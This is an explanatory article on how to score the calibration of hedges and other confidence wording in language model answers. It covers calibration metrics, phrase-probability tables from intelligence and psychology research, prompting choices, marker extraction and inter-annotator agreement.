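# Scoring the calibration of hedges and other expressions of confidence in language model answers

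## Why a hedge needs a number before it can be scored

The wording of a language model's answer often signals how much to trust it. A model may write that something is "probably" true, say that it is "not sure", or simply state the answer. This wording is calibrated if answers are right about as often as it suggests, so answers that sound nearly certain should almost always be right.

Most users have little besides an answer's wording by which to judge the model's confidence. A developer can instruct a model to add a percentage to each answer, or read off the probabilities that the model computes for each piece of text. But commercial services usually hide those probabilities, and Tao, Yeh and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) that users do not typically ask for a confidence score.

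### Markers and plain statements

Linguists use the term epistemic marker for a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is of a claim. "Probably", "I think", "might" and "definitely" are all epistemic markers. A marker that raises the confidence expressed is a strengthener. A marker that lowers it is a hedge, or in some papers a "weakener". An answer with no marker at all is a plain statement. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate the forms with the capital of Mauritania:

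- Plain statement: "It's Nouakchott."
- Strengthener: "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- Hedge: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."

Readers rely on a plain statement about as much as on one with a strengthener. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain statement, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. So anyone who scores a model's wording has to decide how much confidence a plain statement expresses, and cannot skip the answers that contain no marker.

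People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how people and models communicate uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues note that speakers often hedge out of politeness, as in "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". This is a smaller problem with short factual questions, where "might" has little to soften except the claim.

### Two scores for confidence

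Calibration is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model attaches a percentage to every answer. It is calibrated if, of the answers it gives at 70%, 70% are right, and likewise at every other percentage. No finite test can check every possible value, so Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare, within each group, the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

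$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of groups, *n* the number of answers, *n*ₘ the number of answers in group *m*, accₘ the share of that group that is right, and confₘ the group's average confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and gives 60% confidence to the other half and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, where 0 is a perfect score. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

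A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero, but a user still can't tell which 40 answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case, constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, as the reason to report a second score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always reports 60% scores exactly 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

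A model can also have a perfect AUROC but a poor ECE. Suppose the same model gives 20% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 10% to each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its confidence is off by 80 points on the right answers and 10 points on the wrong ones, for an ECE of 0.52. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which confidence never exceeds 0.001 across 10,000 answers but AUROC is still perfect.

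ECE and AUROC can also disagree about which model is better when the hedges are real. Tao and colleagues tested a range of models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, using an ordinary prompt. They then used a small trained model to turn the wording of each answer into a confidence score. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini had an ECE of 0.484 and an AUROC of 0.759, while Alibaba's much larger qwen3-235b had an ECE of 0.297 and an AUROC of 0.510. The Qwen model is clearly better by ECE, but its wording barely separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas gpt-5-mini's does so fairly well. Some of that difference may come from how Tao and colleagues treat refusals, which they leave out of ECE but count as zero confidence in AUROC. A model can therefore raise its AUROC by declining questions it would have got wrong, even if its hedges are no more informative.

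Even a tie on ECE can hide a difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of estimating a model's confidence, with ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet the estimate based on consensus in the model's behavior had more than double the resolution of the one based on its verbal confidence. (Resolution measures how widely accuracy varies from group to group, so a model that reports 60% for everything has none.)

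### Three numbers for one word

The formula for ECE requires a numerical confidence for each answer, so it can't be applied to answers like "It's probably Nouakchott" until "probably" is converted to a number.

AUROC needs only a ranking of the answers by confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, since the confidence models report is often on the wrong scale. But ranking hedges still requires deciding whether "I believe" goes above or below "likely", and where to put a plain statement. A ranking also cannot show that a model sounds too confident overall. If every answer sounded twice as sure as it should, the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, could stay the same.

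The obvious source for a hedge's number is perceived confidence, the probability that readers take an answer's wording to convey. But readers vary widely, and studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite found people using "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent perceived confidence as a spread of values instead of a single one.

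Another approach uses the accuracy of a model's answers instead of readers' interpretations. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, collect all of a model's answers that contain a given marker and compute the share that are correct. They call this share "marker confidence", though "marker accuracy" would be plainer because it doesn't measure anyone's confidence. They state that it differs from the usual sense of verbal confidence, which concerns what the words mean. They argue that people interpret markers differently anyway, and that a marker can still be useful if it goes with a steady level of accuracy.

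The number could also come from the model's internal confidence, or how sure the model is. Researchers usually estimate this by asking the same question many times and measuring how well the answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample extra responses, have another model judge which of them contradict the original sentence, and use the share that do not as the confidence for that sentence. Averaging this over every sentence with "perhaps" in it gives a value for "perhaps". That value may be far from the one people would choose. As Liu and Cohan note, a model might consistently use "perhaps" when its own confidence is high, even though this would be odd English.

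Suppose 100 answers contain "probably", which readers take to mean a 70% chance of being right. Fifty-five of them are right. When a researcher asks the model each question many times, it gives the same answer in 90% of the samples. The three numbers can differ this much without contradiction because a model that has picked up a common misconception in training will repeat it nearly every time.

Is "probably" calibrated here? It depends on what the person asking wants to know.

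Perceived confidence is the number to use when measuring whether a hedge misleads readers. Readers expect about 70 out of 100 answers to be right, but 55 are, so the hedge overstates their accuracy by about 15 points.

If the aim is to predict errors, what readers think does not matter. The relevant number is marker accuracy, 55%, set against the accuracy of the model's other answers. Suppose those are right 85% of the time. Then a program could send every answer with "probably" in it to a human checker and catch errors at three times the rate it would find among the rest. If the other answers are also right only 55% of the time, the word is useless for this purpose. (Checking the 55% against the same 100 answers that produced it proves nothing, of course. The test is whether it holds on new ones.)

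If the question is whether the model reports its own state, its hedge should be compared with its internal confidence. The model settles on the same answer 90% of the time but says "probably", which people take to mean 70%, so the hedge understates its internal confidence.

So the same word in the same answers is overconfident compared with the model's accuracy and underconfident compared with its consistency. These errors need opposite corrections, since replacing "probably" with "almost certainly" would describe the model's state better but mislead readers more. Calling a model's hedges "miscalibrated" therefore means little unless the writer specifies which comparison was made.

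### From intelligence reports to chatbots

This problem predates language models. In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, all of whom had approved the wording. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance.

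His remedy was a phrase table, a list that gives each epistemic marker a probability. At first Kent and a colleague took eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to them, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They started again from five numbers and found words to fit:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
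| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Even Kent did not follow his own scheme exactly. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", at 30%, but in a note to readers he explains it as about one chance in four. Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the "poets", resisted the whole scheme, and one complained that it gave language a bogus precision. According to the introduction to a later copy of Kent's essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail".

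Kent wrote his table for the people drafting the reports, who were supposed to decide the odds and then choose the word. Someone scoring a language model has to infer the odds from the word, without an agreed table that determines which words the model uses.

In *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots' "linguistic calibration", the match between the doubt or confidence a model expresses in words and the likelihood that its answer is right. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot designed for small talk, and had people label each answer as right or wrong and as confident, doubtful or an admission of ignorance. BlenderBot got fewer than 5% of the questions right. It answered more than a quarter of the questions confidently, but only 14% of those answers were correct.

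They then trained a second model to predict whether an answer was right, and used its prediction to decide how confidently BlenderBot should phrase the answer. Confident answers were now correct 38.9% of the time, and their number fell from 1,062 to 72 of the 3,793 test answers. Mielke and colleagues did this without giving any phrase a number, because labels were enough to show that the confident answers had become more reliable. But measuring how far 38.9% still falls short requires deciding how often a confident answer should be correct, such as 80% or 95% of the time.

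## Collecting answers and marking the hedges in them

The first choice in collecting answers is whether to instruct the model to express uncertainty. Its hedging is called requested if it gets that instruction and spontaneous if it is only asked the question. The same model can look badly calibrated in one condition and fairly well calibrated in the other.

### Asking for hedges

Tao and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to ten models with two prompts. The plain prompt asked for a succinct, full answer of at most one sentence. The other prompt added that if the model was uncertain, it should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". They scored both sets of answers with the same trained rater. Six of the ten models show the range of results:

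| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, hedging requested | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, hedging requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.614 | 0.326 | 0.694 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.193 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.578 | 0.431 | 0.497 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

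Both scores improved for all ten models, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 has a lower ECE than Claude Sonnet 4 under the plain prompt, but a much higher one when the prompt requests hedges. A ranking of models by their hedging therefore partly reflects how they respond to one added sentence in the prompt.

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it. That fits Claude Sonnet 4 well but GPT-5 poorly, because GPT-5's wording still barely separated right answers from wrong ones when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. GPT-5 hedged better under both prompts when it could reason for about 1,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) before answering, so the record should include the reasoning setting as well as the prompt.

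ECE excludes refusals, so the two ECE columns cover different questions if the added sentence changes how often a model declines to answer. Scorers who compare prompts should therefore report the refusal rate and accuracy under each prompt.

The wording of the request matters too. Tao and colleagues asked for a hedge only if the model was uncertain. Liu and Cohan set no such condition. They used a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the question) to ask for "only your hedged answer", with at most one marker per sentence. Zhou and colleagues used 49 prompts, including one that instructed the model to "incorporate a hedge or a strengthener". A model that follows an unconditional instruction will hedge even when it has no doubt, so readers can learn about its confidence only from which hedge it chooses.

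A plain prompt is right for finding out what users normally see, but it produces few markers. Zhou and colleagues found markers in 5% of answers to a plain prompt and in 65% when the prompt explicitly asked for them. Asking for hedges suits a developer who wants to know whether an instruction would produce useful warnings, or a researcher who needs many examples of each phrase.

Even the plain prompts in these experiments differ from what most users type. Tao and colleagues asked models to answer in one sentence at most, which leaves less room for a caveat. Their results from plain prompts may therefore understate how much models hedge in longer replies.

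### Choosing the questions

The questions should range from easy to hard for the model under test. GPT-5-mini gets about 20% of SimpleQA right but nearly 60% of NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Under the plain prompt, its ECE is 0.484 on SimpleQA and 0.254 on NQ-Open.

A gap like that can arise without any change in how a model hedges. Suppose a model never hedges, and the scorer takes a plain statement to express 95% confidence. The model's ECE is 0.75 on questions it gets right 20% of the time, 0.35 on questions it gets right 60% of the time, and zero on questions it gets right 95% of the time. A model that cannot express doubt would therefore get a perfect score on a test made only of easy questions, while a model that hedges everything would score well on a test made only of very hard ones.

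Combining easy and hard question sets can make a model's hedges look more informative than they are within either set. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 obscure trivia questions right and 90 of 100 school science questions right, and it hedges every trivia answer and no science answer. Within each set, the hedges don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, but the AUROC for all 200 answers together is about 0.85. The hedges do show which kind of question is harder for the model, which is somewhat useful, but they don't help a user who asks only trivia questions. Reports should therefore give the score for each set next to the combined score.

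Each question also has to make sense by itself. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that leave out something essential. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each without its main subject, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" But 14 of the original questions came from a multiple-choice test and referred to options that the models never saw ("Which of the following..."). When models answered these 14 anyway, they were wrong more than 90% of the time. Including such questions makes every model look more overconfident than it is.

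Empty replies can also be marked wrongly. In another part of the same study, on safety warnings, a server error left four replies empty, and the raters marked each one as lacking a warning. Sadi and colleagues later removed these replies as missing data. In a study of hedging, the same mistake would count an empty reply as an answer without a hedge.

### Finding the markers

The cheapest way to find markers is to search the answers for words on a list. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, sort English expressions of uncertainty into three grammatical types, all of which a list has to cover:

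- adjectives and adverbs, such as "probable" and "certainly"
- verbs of attitude, such as "believe" and "doubt"
- auxiliary verbs, such as "may" and "must"

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, describe one such list in full. They had models judge who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit, then counted tentative and confident words in the models' explanations. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any form of "seem" or "appear". Seven adverbs, including "clearly" and "definitely", count as strengtheners. The program matches whole words, so it does not find "may" inside "maybe". It also ignores a match if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears among the three words before it.

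The negation rule stops "not clearly" from counting as a strengthener, but it discards the phrase, which should arguably count as a hedge. It would also discard the hedge "probably" in "Not Dakar, probably Nouakchott". The list includes "uncertain" but lacks "not certain", and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that they only partly capture phrases like "I'm not entirely sure, but...". The list also lacks "think" and "believe", so "I think it's Nouakchott" would count as a plain statement.

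A list of hedges made for one kind of text may fail on another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but none of the 200 uses they checked was a hedge. In a moral dispute, "Your reaction is reasonable" is a verdict. In answers to factual questions, the search would, for example, mistake the month in "13 May 2004" for the hedge "may", because it ignores capitalization.

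Zhou and colleagues avoided some of this by building their patterns from the answers themselves. They read the models' responses, wrote search patterns for the markers they saw, and checked 100 random examples by hand. They did this six times, until accuracy passed 90%, and ended with 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges. They warn that other researchers may need to adapt the patterns to new material. Anyone who does so should also read some answers in which the program found no markers, because checking only its matches won't show what it missed.

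A language model can do the extraction instead. Liu and Cohan split each response into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, list the markers in each one. They told it to list only phrases general enough to fit into a sentence about any subject, which includes "all signs point to" but excludes "historical documentation confirms".

That rule relates to Li and colleagues' distinction between evidence (where a claim comes from) and commitment (how sure the speaker is). "According to Wikipedia, it's Nouakchott" gives a source but no degree of confidence. Readers may well still take it as a sign of confidence, so a scorer needs a rule for such phrases before marking starts.

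Liu and Cohan checked the extraction against their own annotation of 300 samples. Of the phrases the model extracted, 97% were markers (precision 0.97), and it missed none of the markers the annotators had found (recall 1.0). A short word list probably wouldn't match that, since models also hedge with phrases like "sounds familiar" or "is what comes to mind". But the models that wrote the answers were told to use at most one marker per sentence, so extraction from ordinary replies is probably harder.

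Human coders are slow, but they can judge how a phrase is used in context. Sadi and colleagues coded spontaneous hedging by hand as "hedged" (words like "I think" and "might"), "qualified" ("likely" and "generally") or "assertive" ("definitely"). For a large set of answers, a sensible compromise is to have a model extract the phrases and have people check a sample, plus every answer of a kind known to cause problems.

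### Hard cases

Most disagreements about hedges come from a few recurring forms. The table gives a workable label for each when the question asks for a single fact:

| Wording | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain it's Nouakchott" | Hedge | "Not" reverses "certain" |
| "He was about 20" | Approximation | The figure is loose, whatever the speaker's confidence |
| "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae" | Plain statement | "Often" describes how frequently something is true |
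| "You might like to know that it's Nouakchott" | Plain statement | "Might" is polite |
| "It's Nouakchott, which may be the largest city in the Sahara" | Plain statement | The hedge is on a side claim |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" | Hedge, two markers | Both apply to the same answer |
| "I don't know" | Refusal | There is no answer to be sure or unsure of |
| "I'm not sure which team you mean" | Request for clarification | The doubt is about the question |

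An annotator can often tell whether a word is a hedge by removing it and checking whether the claim itself changes. "He was probably 20" and "He was 20" make the same claim with different confidence, so "probably" is a hedge. Removing "about" from "He was about 20" makes the claim more exact, so "about" is part of the claim. Removing "often" also changes the claim, but the word is easy to mistake for a hedge. When GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton", Liu and Cohan's extraction model listed "often" as a marker.

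Approximations should have their own label because they sometimes reflect doubt. Tao and colleagues had models write the same answer, that a pianist was 20 at the time of an event, at several levels of confidence. In their printed example, "about 20" and "around 20" appear at the moderate, low and lowest levels but not at the highest, which has "exactly 20" and "precisely 20". With a separate label, a scorer can run the analysis with and without approximations counted as hedges and see whether the results change.

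Approximations also affect how answers are graded. Tao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the true figure is 120,000, their instructions were to mark "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. ECE excludes answers marked not attempted, so adding "around" removes this wrong answer from the calculation.

In other cases, a hedge does not change the grade. Under the instructions, graders mark "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as a correct answer about Barack Obama's children, and they mark a hedged wrong name as incorrect. This is the right rule for calibration because leniency toward hedged errors would make hedged answers look more accurate than they are.

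A false side claim can also make an answer incorrect when the model has declined to answer the actual question. In one of the grading examples, the model says it doesn't know the names of Obama's children but adds that he has three. He has two, so the answer is graded incorrect. Calling this a "hedged wrong answer" would be inaccurate, because the model expressed uncertainty only about the names and stated the wrong number without a hedge.

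The answer and its hedge may also be in different sentences, as in "It's Nouakchott. I'm not completely sure, though." A program that processes each sentence separately will record an unhedged answer and a hedge with no answer attached. Liu and Cohan reduced this risk by telling models to reply in a single sentence if possible. With longer replies, the coder should first find the words that answer the question and then look for every marker that applies to them.

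An answer with several markers is hard to score because their strengths may combine or conflict. An example in Liu and Cohan's extraction prompt begins "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe", where a near-certain phrase expresses extreme doubt. Liu and Cohan discard sentences with more than one marker. When they dropped the one-marker instruction for three models, the average was usually between 1 and 1.4 markers per sentence. At an average of 1.3, 30% of sentences could contain two markers and be discarded, and those sentences may be the ones that express the most doubt. When scoring whole answers, it is safer to keep all the markers and rate the wording as a whole.

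A refusal can score at either end of the confidence scale, depending on the convention. The AUROC figures above treat "I don't know" as zero confidence, but under an alternative rating prompt that Tao and colleagues tested, a reply that avoids the question scores 1.0, the maximum, because it makes no assertion that could be doubtful. Recording refusals separately lets anyone apply either convention later or leave refusals out.

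Requests for clarification are the easiest to get wrong, because they often contain hedging words. Sadi and colleagues quote the reply "I'm not sure which team you're referring to—could you provide more context?" Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word list would mark this as hedged, but only because of the polite "could"; it would miss "I'm not sure". A coder should treat the reply as an answer only if it also commits to one, as in "I'm not sure which team you mean, but if it's Arsenal, the answer is 1886."

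### Grouping the markers

Models phrase the same hedge in many ways, and a phrase that appears only twice provides too little data for a reliable estimate. Liu and Cohan, for example, use only markers that appear at least ten times. The next step is therefore to merge variants, such as "possible" with "possibly" or "I am fairly certain" with "fairly certain".

Merging phrases of different strength is a mistake. Liu and Cohan merged phrases with a second prompt that explicitly forbade combining "probably" with "possibly". The prompt also kept "not certain" apart from "uncertain", which is cautious but sensible, since a scorer can combine the two groups later.

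Some of the prompt's other examples are less careful, because they drop or blur words that might change how sure a sentence sounds. The prompt reduces both "appears to likely" and "appears to probably" to "appears to", and it merges "most possibly" with "most likely". Keeping the original phrase next to its merged form lets a reader check whether such choices affect the result.

Answers without any marker need their own group. Liu and Cohan treat the absence of a hedge as a special marker and analyze it like the others. Sadi and colleagues instead put plain statements under "qualified", together with "likely" and "generally". The answers they report as "unhedged", including those in their figures for unhedged errors, may therefore contain "likely", which most people would call a hedge.

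Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also lose the distinction, because they subtract the number of hedges from the number of strengtheners and divide by the length of the text. An explanation with one of each scores zero, the same as an explanation with neither. That may be acceptable for tracking the tone of long explanations, but plain statements make up most answers to factual questions, and this score would not separate them from answers whose hedges and strengtheners cancel out.

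### Checking the labels

To find out whether coders apply the definitions in the same way, two of them should label some of the same answers independently. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who rarely use the label "hedged" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

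Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 answers as hedged. Both mark the same 12 answers and leave the same 72 unmarked, so they agree on 84%. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. This lower figure reflects a real disagreement about hedges, since the second coder marked only 12 of the 20 answers that the first coder marked.

Kappa can also be too low when one label is very rare. Two reviewers for van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked whether 100 edited stories had the intended change. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed on 98%. But chance agreement was also 98%, which made kappa 0. Spontaneous hedges are rare enough for the same thing to happen. The remedy is to report raw agreement as well as kappa, and to include extra hedged answers in the sample that both coders label.

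In the study by Sadi and colleagues, kappa for hedging was 0.498 on 359 replies that both raters had coded. The raters then reread their definitions and rescored the hedging column, as their protocol allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0. The increase shows that they had settled on a common rule for these replies, but it is weak evidence of how other people would apply the definitions. The initial kappa is probably a better guide to that, and a new sample would have been better still.

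Perfect agreement would not prove that the labels are valid, either, because two raters can make the same mistake. Sadi and colleagues found such a mistake in their correctness labels. Their rules counted a reply that only asked for clarification as an abstention, neither right nor wrong, but the raters had marked many such replies as wrong and a few as correct. Kappa for correctness was still 0.853, with agreement on 92.5% of 120 replies. Both raters had marked all 19 of the clarification requests and refusals among those 120 as incorrect, which raised their agreement.

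The team then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained language of clarification or refusal, which an AI system helped to flag. They changed 247 labels to abstentions, 238 of them on the questions with a missing subject. The corrected data contain 251 abstentions; in the other four, the model ran out of space before producing any text. So the raters had left the abstention category empty, even though about a third of the replies to the incomplete questions belonged in it. Sadi and colleagues point out that comparing the labels the raters used with the categories in the rules would have exposed the problem before any analysis.

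Counting requests for clarification as hedged answers can make a model's hedges look like a much better warning of error than they are. Suppose 100 hedged answers include 50 correct ones. If a coder adds 50 requests for clarification to this group because they contain "I'm not sure", and a grader marks them all wrong, the measured accuracy of hedged answers drops from 50% to 33%. A second coder who made the same mistake would agree with the first, so comparing their labels would not reveal it.

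## Taking the numbers from surveys of human readers

After grouping the markers, the scorer has to give each group a number for how much confidence readers perceive in it. The obvious way to get these numbers is to ask people. Psychologists have done this since the 1960s, and most of the phrase tables that researchers now apply to language models reuse their data.

### Asking for a number, a range or a fit

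In the simplest survey, people give one number for each phrase. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) had 188 people give a probability for each of 41 words and phrases. The average answer becomes the table entry, such as 72% for "likely". The averages for opposite phrases did not add up to 100%. For example, "quite likely" averaged 79% and "quite unlikely" averaged 11%, so a scorer can't fill a gap in a table by subtracting the opposite phrase's average from 100%.

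A single number doesn't show whether someone thinks "likely" means exactly 72% or anything from 55% to 90%. Researchers can ask each person for the lowest and highest probability the phrase could stand for. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) included this question. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports a median width for these ranges of about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

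Some published ranges describe a group's answers rather than one reader's. The usual source for phrase ranges is Beyth-Marom's 1982 study of political forecasters, which gives "likely" a range of 55% to 85%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses these figures and describes them as interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of a group's answers. A wide interquartile range means that people disagree with one another, whereas a wide personal range means that the word is vague even to one reader.

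The most detailed format is the membership function, which gives every probability a score between 0 and 1 for how well the phrase fits it. Wallsten and colleagues measured these functions by showing people two wheels of chance, like board-game spinners, with different probabilities. People said which wheel the phrase described better, and by how much. Many such comparisons produce one person's membership function for one phrase.

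Suppose a reader's curve for "probable" has these values:

| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

To get a single number from the curve, a scorer can take the peak, 70%, or the average probability weighted by fit:

$$W=\frac{\sum_p p\,\mu(p)}{\sum_p \mu(p)}=\frac{2.16}{3.0}=0.72$$

Here *μ*(*p*) is the fit of the phrase at probability *p*. The average is slightly above the peak because this reader accepts "probable" more readily for 80% than for 60%. The fits do not have to add up to 1, since they are not the chances that a speaker means each value.

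The curves differ between people in shape as well as position. Wallsten and Budescu report that 67% of the curves for "unlikely" rose to a peak and then fell, while 25% fell steadily from the lowest probability. For that quarter of readers, "unlikely" best described events with almost no chance of happening.

Building a long table from membership functions is slow because each phrase needs many judgments. It may also be unnecessary if the table only needs averages. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people for the best single number for each of 18 expressions, the range of numbers that fit each expression, and the expressions that fit each number. The results from the three questions agreed closely.

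### The tables now used on models

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018. Their samples ranged from 11 to 683 people, with a median of 70, and about half consisted of students. The meta-analysis covers 35 phrases, each from at least four studies, and includes only studies that asked participants for a probability or percentage. The averages run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies differed by more than chance would explain, so the pooled average partly depends on which studies were included.

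Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), in *Perception of Probability Words*, asked contacts on social media about 17 phrases and got 123 replies, mostly from undergraduates. The sample is small and informal, but the results include both the median and the middle half of the answers. About 86% of the answers ended in 0 or 5, so a difference of two or three points between phrases means little.

Duan and colleagues compiled the longest table, with 115 phrases. They combined Lichtenstein and Newman's averages, the midpoints of Beyth-Marom's ranges, Vogel and colleagues' pooled averages, and ratings from a 2009 study by Wesson and Pulford that used a scale from 1 to 7.

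Other researchers need to go from numbers to words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used Vogel and colleagues' results to divide the whole scale into nine steps with one phrase each, then used the steps to train models to hedge. The three tables compare as follows:

| Phrase | Fagen-Ulmschneider: median (middle half) | Duan and colleagues: value (ratings) | Eikema and colleagues: step |
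|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | – | 96% (905) | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95% (90–98%) | 92% (782) | – |
| Very likely | – | 85% (1,079) | 80–90% |
| Probable | 70% (60–75%) | 68% (2,311) | – |
| Likely | 70% (65–75%) | 66% (2,227) | 55–70% |
| I think it's | – | 63% (96) | – |
| Possible | – | 46% (2,663) | 40–55% |
| Maybe | – | 45% (670) | – |
| Not sure | – | 42% (96) | – |
| Unlikely | 20% (10–30%) | 20% (1,752) | 20–30% |

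The tables give similar numbers for common words, but they are not fully independent, because Duan and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues both draw on Vogel and colleagues. A separate review of medical studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), puts "very likely" at 84%, almost the same as Duan and colleagues' figure.

The numbers for rarer phrases are less reliable. "Reasonably possible" is 62% in the meta-analysis but 50% in the table by Duan and colleagues, even though that table draws on the meta-analysis. "Impossible" is 7% in one and 0% in the other. Duan and colleagues say they weighted the sources "by study prominence and term frequency where applicable", which is too vague to reproduce. The table may also count Lichtenstein and Newman's data twice, because their study is one of the 21 in the meta-analysis.

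Nearly half of the 115 phrases have fewer than 100 ratings each, including most of the ones that sound like a chatbot, such as "I think it's" and "I'm not sure, but it may be". Combining different groups of raters also produces odd results, with "absolutely certain" (92%) scoring lower than "certain" (96%), and "quite probable" (60%) lower than "probable" (68%).

Another problem is how Duan and colleagues convert the 7-point scale to percentages. They space the scores evenly, so 1 becomes 0%, 4 becomes 50% and 7 becomes 100%. But someone who gives a phrase the middle score for confidence may not mean that the claim has an even chance of being true. "Don't know" is 43% in the table, which makes little sense for a model that has declined to answer. The table also includes words for frequency, such as "usually", "seldom" and "rare".

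Even so, the values carry some information about models. When Duan and colleagues prompted two models to hedge and scored the answers with this table, AUROC was above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o on school math problems, where AUROC was about 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones. (They then fitted a second table to the models' own accuracy, which is a different way to get the numbers.)

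### What an average hides

In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, the meaning of "possible" ranged from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Everyone might think "possible" means about 42%, or half might think it means 17% and half 67%, and the average would be the same. If a model's "possible" answers are right 42% of the time, the model looks perfectly calibrated in both cases, but in the second every reader is wrong by 25 points.

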